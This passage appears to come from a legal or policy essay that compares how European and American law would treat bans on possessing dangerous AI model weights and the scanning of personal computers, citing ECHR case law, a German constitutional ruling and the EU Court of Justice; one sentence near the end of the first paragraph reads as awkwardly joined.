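European courts usually ask whether a restriction is proportionate, meaning it has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and Article 10 protects expression, including the right to receive information. Both articles allow restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society", for instance to prevent crime. Europe has no general counterpart to *Stanley*, which helps explain how Britain could make it a crime to possess certain pornography and certain AI models. If American courts treated weights as speech,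 a ban on possessing dangerous weights would therefore probably be more likely to survive a legal challenge in Europe than in the United States.

European law is less favourable to scanning everyone. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia couldn't make Telegram weaken encryption for all its users to read some users' messages. In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of personal computers. The court allowed the authorities to access one secretly only when there was evidence of a concrete danger to something as important as human life, and normally only with a judge's permission. Unlike the Fourth Amendment, EU data protection law also restricts scanning by companies.

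In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice allowed an exception for national security, ruling that governments facing a serious and genuine threat could make telecommunications companies store data about everyone's communications for a limited time. The ruling covered records of who contacted whom, not the contents of private computers. A government that believed a downloaded model could help cause a pandemic would probably try to extend the ruling to those contents.
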